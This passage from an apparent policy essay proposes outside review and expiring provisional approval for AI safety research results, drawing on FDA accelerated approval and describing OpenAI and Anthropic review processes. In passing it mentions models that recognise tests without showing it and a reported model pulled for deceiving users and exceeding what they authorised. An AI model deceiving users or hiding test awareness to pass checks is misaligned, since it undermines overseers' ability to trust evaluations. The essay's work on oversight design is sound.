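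The follow-up often comes late. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. For 35 of those, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion over four years on drugs with overdue trials.

The results are also less reassuring than the first approvals suggested. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of them. The FDA nonetheless converted 29 to regular approval, some based on another substitute measure. Ten were withdrawn, and the other seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

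Withdrawal can be slow even after a trial has a clear result. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 a larger trial found no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

These figures show how easily a provisional approval becomes a lasting one when the company earns money in the meantime, but they don't show that accelerated approval was a mistake, because some patients got effective drugs years earlier. In December 2022, Congress made withdrawal faster and let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval.

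Provisional approval of the deception method could adopt both changes. An outside team's test would have to be under way before the developer relied on the method, and the approval would expire on a set date unless the team had confirmed the result. Because expiry would be automatic, the developer would have to get the test finished or stop counting the method as evidence of safety, and reviewers would avoid a dispute like the one over Makena.

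### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI has described a check before training continues, but its own staff carry it out. In its 28 September post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

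*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, summarises the procedure. After the training team writes its safety case, a colleague writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in it and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the team has to respond. A group of senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then reviews the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, OpenAI is supposed to have a plan ready to pause all the affected training. When it published the guidelines, the company said it was still putting them into practice.

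The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. In November, OpenAI described the later stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before its public release. OpenAI says these decisions "may be reviewed" with its internal Safety Advisory Group, which does not commit it to reviewing all of them that way.

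This gate applies to training runs and models, so it would cover the flawed deception study only if the training team cited that study in a safety case. Whoever writes the dissent report might then ask how the agents had named their tests. OpenAI's guidelines also include tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block a run. That safeguard targets the problem in the example, although a model that recognised the tests without showing it could still pass.

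OpenAI's internal gate has stopped at least one release. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the company scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests found that it deceived users more than its predecessor and went beyond what they had authorised. This is good evidence that the company will act on an alarming test result, but the flawed study's result is reassuring, so it would give the company no reason to stop. Altman described the decision as fairly routine because the model wouldn't have been good for users, so the commercial cost of stopping may have been lower than usual.

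Outsiders have no veto at any of these stages. The guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check whether a safety case is sound, and Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research can publish its conclusions about OpenAI's training, but neither arrangement lets an outsider pause a run. An OpenAI board committee can delay a release until the company meets safety conditions, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. Its members aren't ordinary employees, but they help govern the company, so they aren't outside reviewers.

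Even an outsider's access depends on the company. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation and a co-lead of the safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR and announced new assessments with it the following month, although METR got less than it had proposed.

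Anthropic relies more on review after the fact. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which also governs its risk reports, says that evaluations of capabilities and alignment will be "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. This wording lets Anthropic decide whether to involve outsiders at all. The company promises only to work towards regular outside review of its risk reports. Neither commitment requires it to wait for the reviewers' findings.

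Reviews have tended to arrive after the decisions they concern. In May, METR published its criticism of the February 2026 report's section on automated research, when people had been using Claude Opus 4.6 for months. It finished reviewing the August report in November. METR's staff inside Anthropic may now spot a problem much earlier, but they can't stop the company from training or releasing a model while they investigate.

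Charnock and colleagues want a government body, as embedded assessment matures, to receive particularly serious concerns that the company's own oversight has failed to address. Outside review could then stop a result from being used, but only if the government body had the power to halt the work. At present, an outside reviewer who thinks a developer is about to rely on a bad study can tell the company and, if the contract allows, its board or the public.

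### Gating a few results and auditing the rest

A mixed scheme would use gates only where a mistake would be harmful and hard to undo. Suppose a developer's agents produce 100 results in a month, and five of them resemble the third row of the table, where staff want to monitor a model less because it seems honest. Gating those five would add 100 in value and 50 in cost. If the other 95 resemble the second row, gating them would add 95 in value and 950 in cost. The cost would be lower if reviewers worked on many results at once, but a small outside team can't do that.

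Such a team could still review the five decisive results. Six people have about 120 working days in a month. If they spent ten days on each decisive result, they could rerun the decisive experiments and design new tests instead of just reading the code. They would have 70 days left, enough to audit 23 ordinary results at three days each.

To find the decisive results, reviewers could remove each one in turn from the safety assessment and see whether the conclusion still holds. If the developer could no longer justify monitoring the model less without the deception study, that study needs outside review before it is used. Reviewers should also remove results that share an assumption together. When ten papers rest on one theory, removing any single paper changes very little, so if reviewers only removed papers one at a time, a developer could avoid prior review by splitting one important study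 into ten small ones.

The developer shouldn't do this sorting alone, because it gains time whenever it labels a result as ordinary. Reviewers could sort the results from a list of what the assessment depends on, then check a few labels during audits. If an audit found a serious error in an ordinary result, every result built on it would move to the gate until someone had rechecked that result. Incidents could have the same effect. If a model trained with the new method lied to a customer, the developer would stop relying on the method that day without waiting for the next scheduled audit.

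The scheme also needs a rule for reviews that run late. A good default is to let the developer keep using the method but not relax any safeguard because of it. Both sides would then have a reason to finish, although the developer's would be stronger. Approving the result automatically at the deadline would reward the developer for handing over its logs slowly, while blocking it until the review ends could let an overworked reviewer hold up a release indefinitely.

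A developer could adopt all of this by contract, but without a law it could still break the contract. It could make that harder by agreeing in advance to give its board written reasons, and to let reviewers announce the override, whenever it relies on a result they have rejected or not yet passed. OpenAI's training teams already have to answer a colleague's dissent report before senior leaders review a run. Letting an outsider write that report, and publish it if the leaders approve the run anyway, would be a fairly small change.
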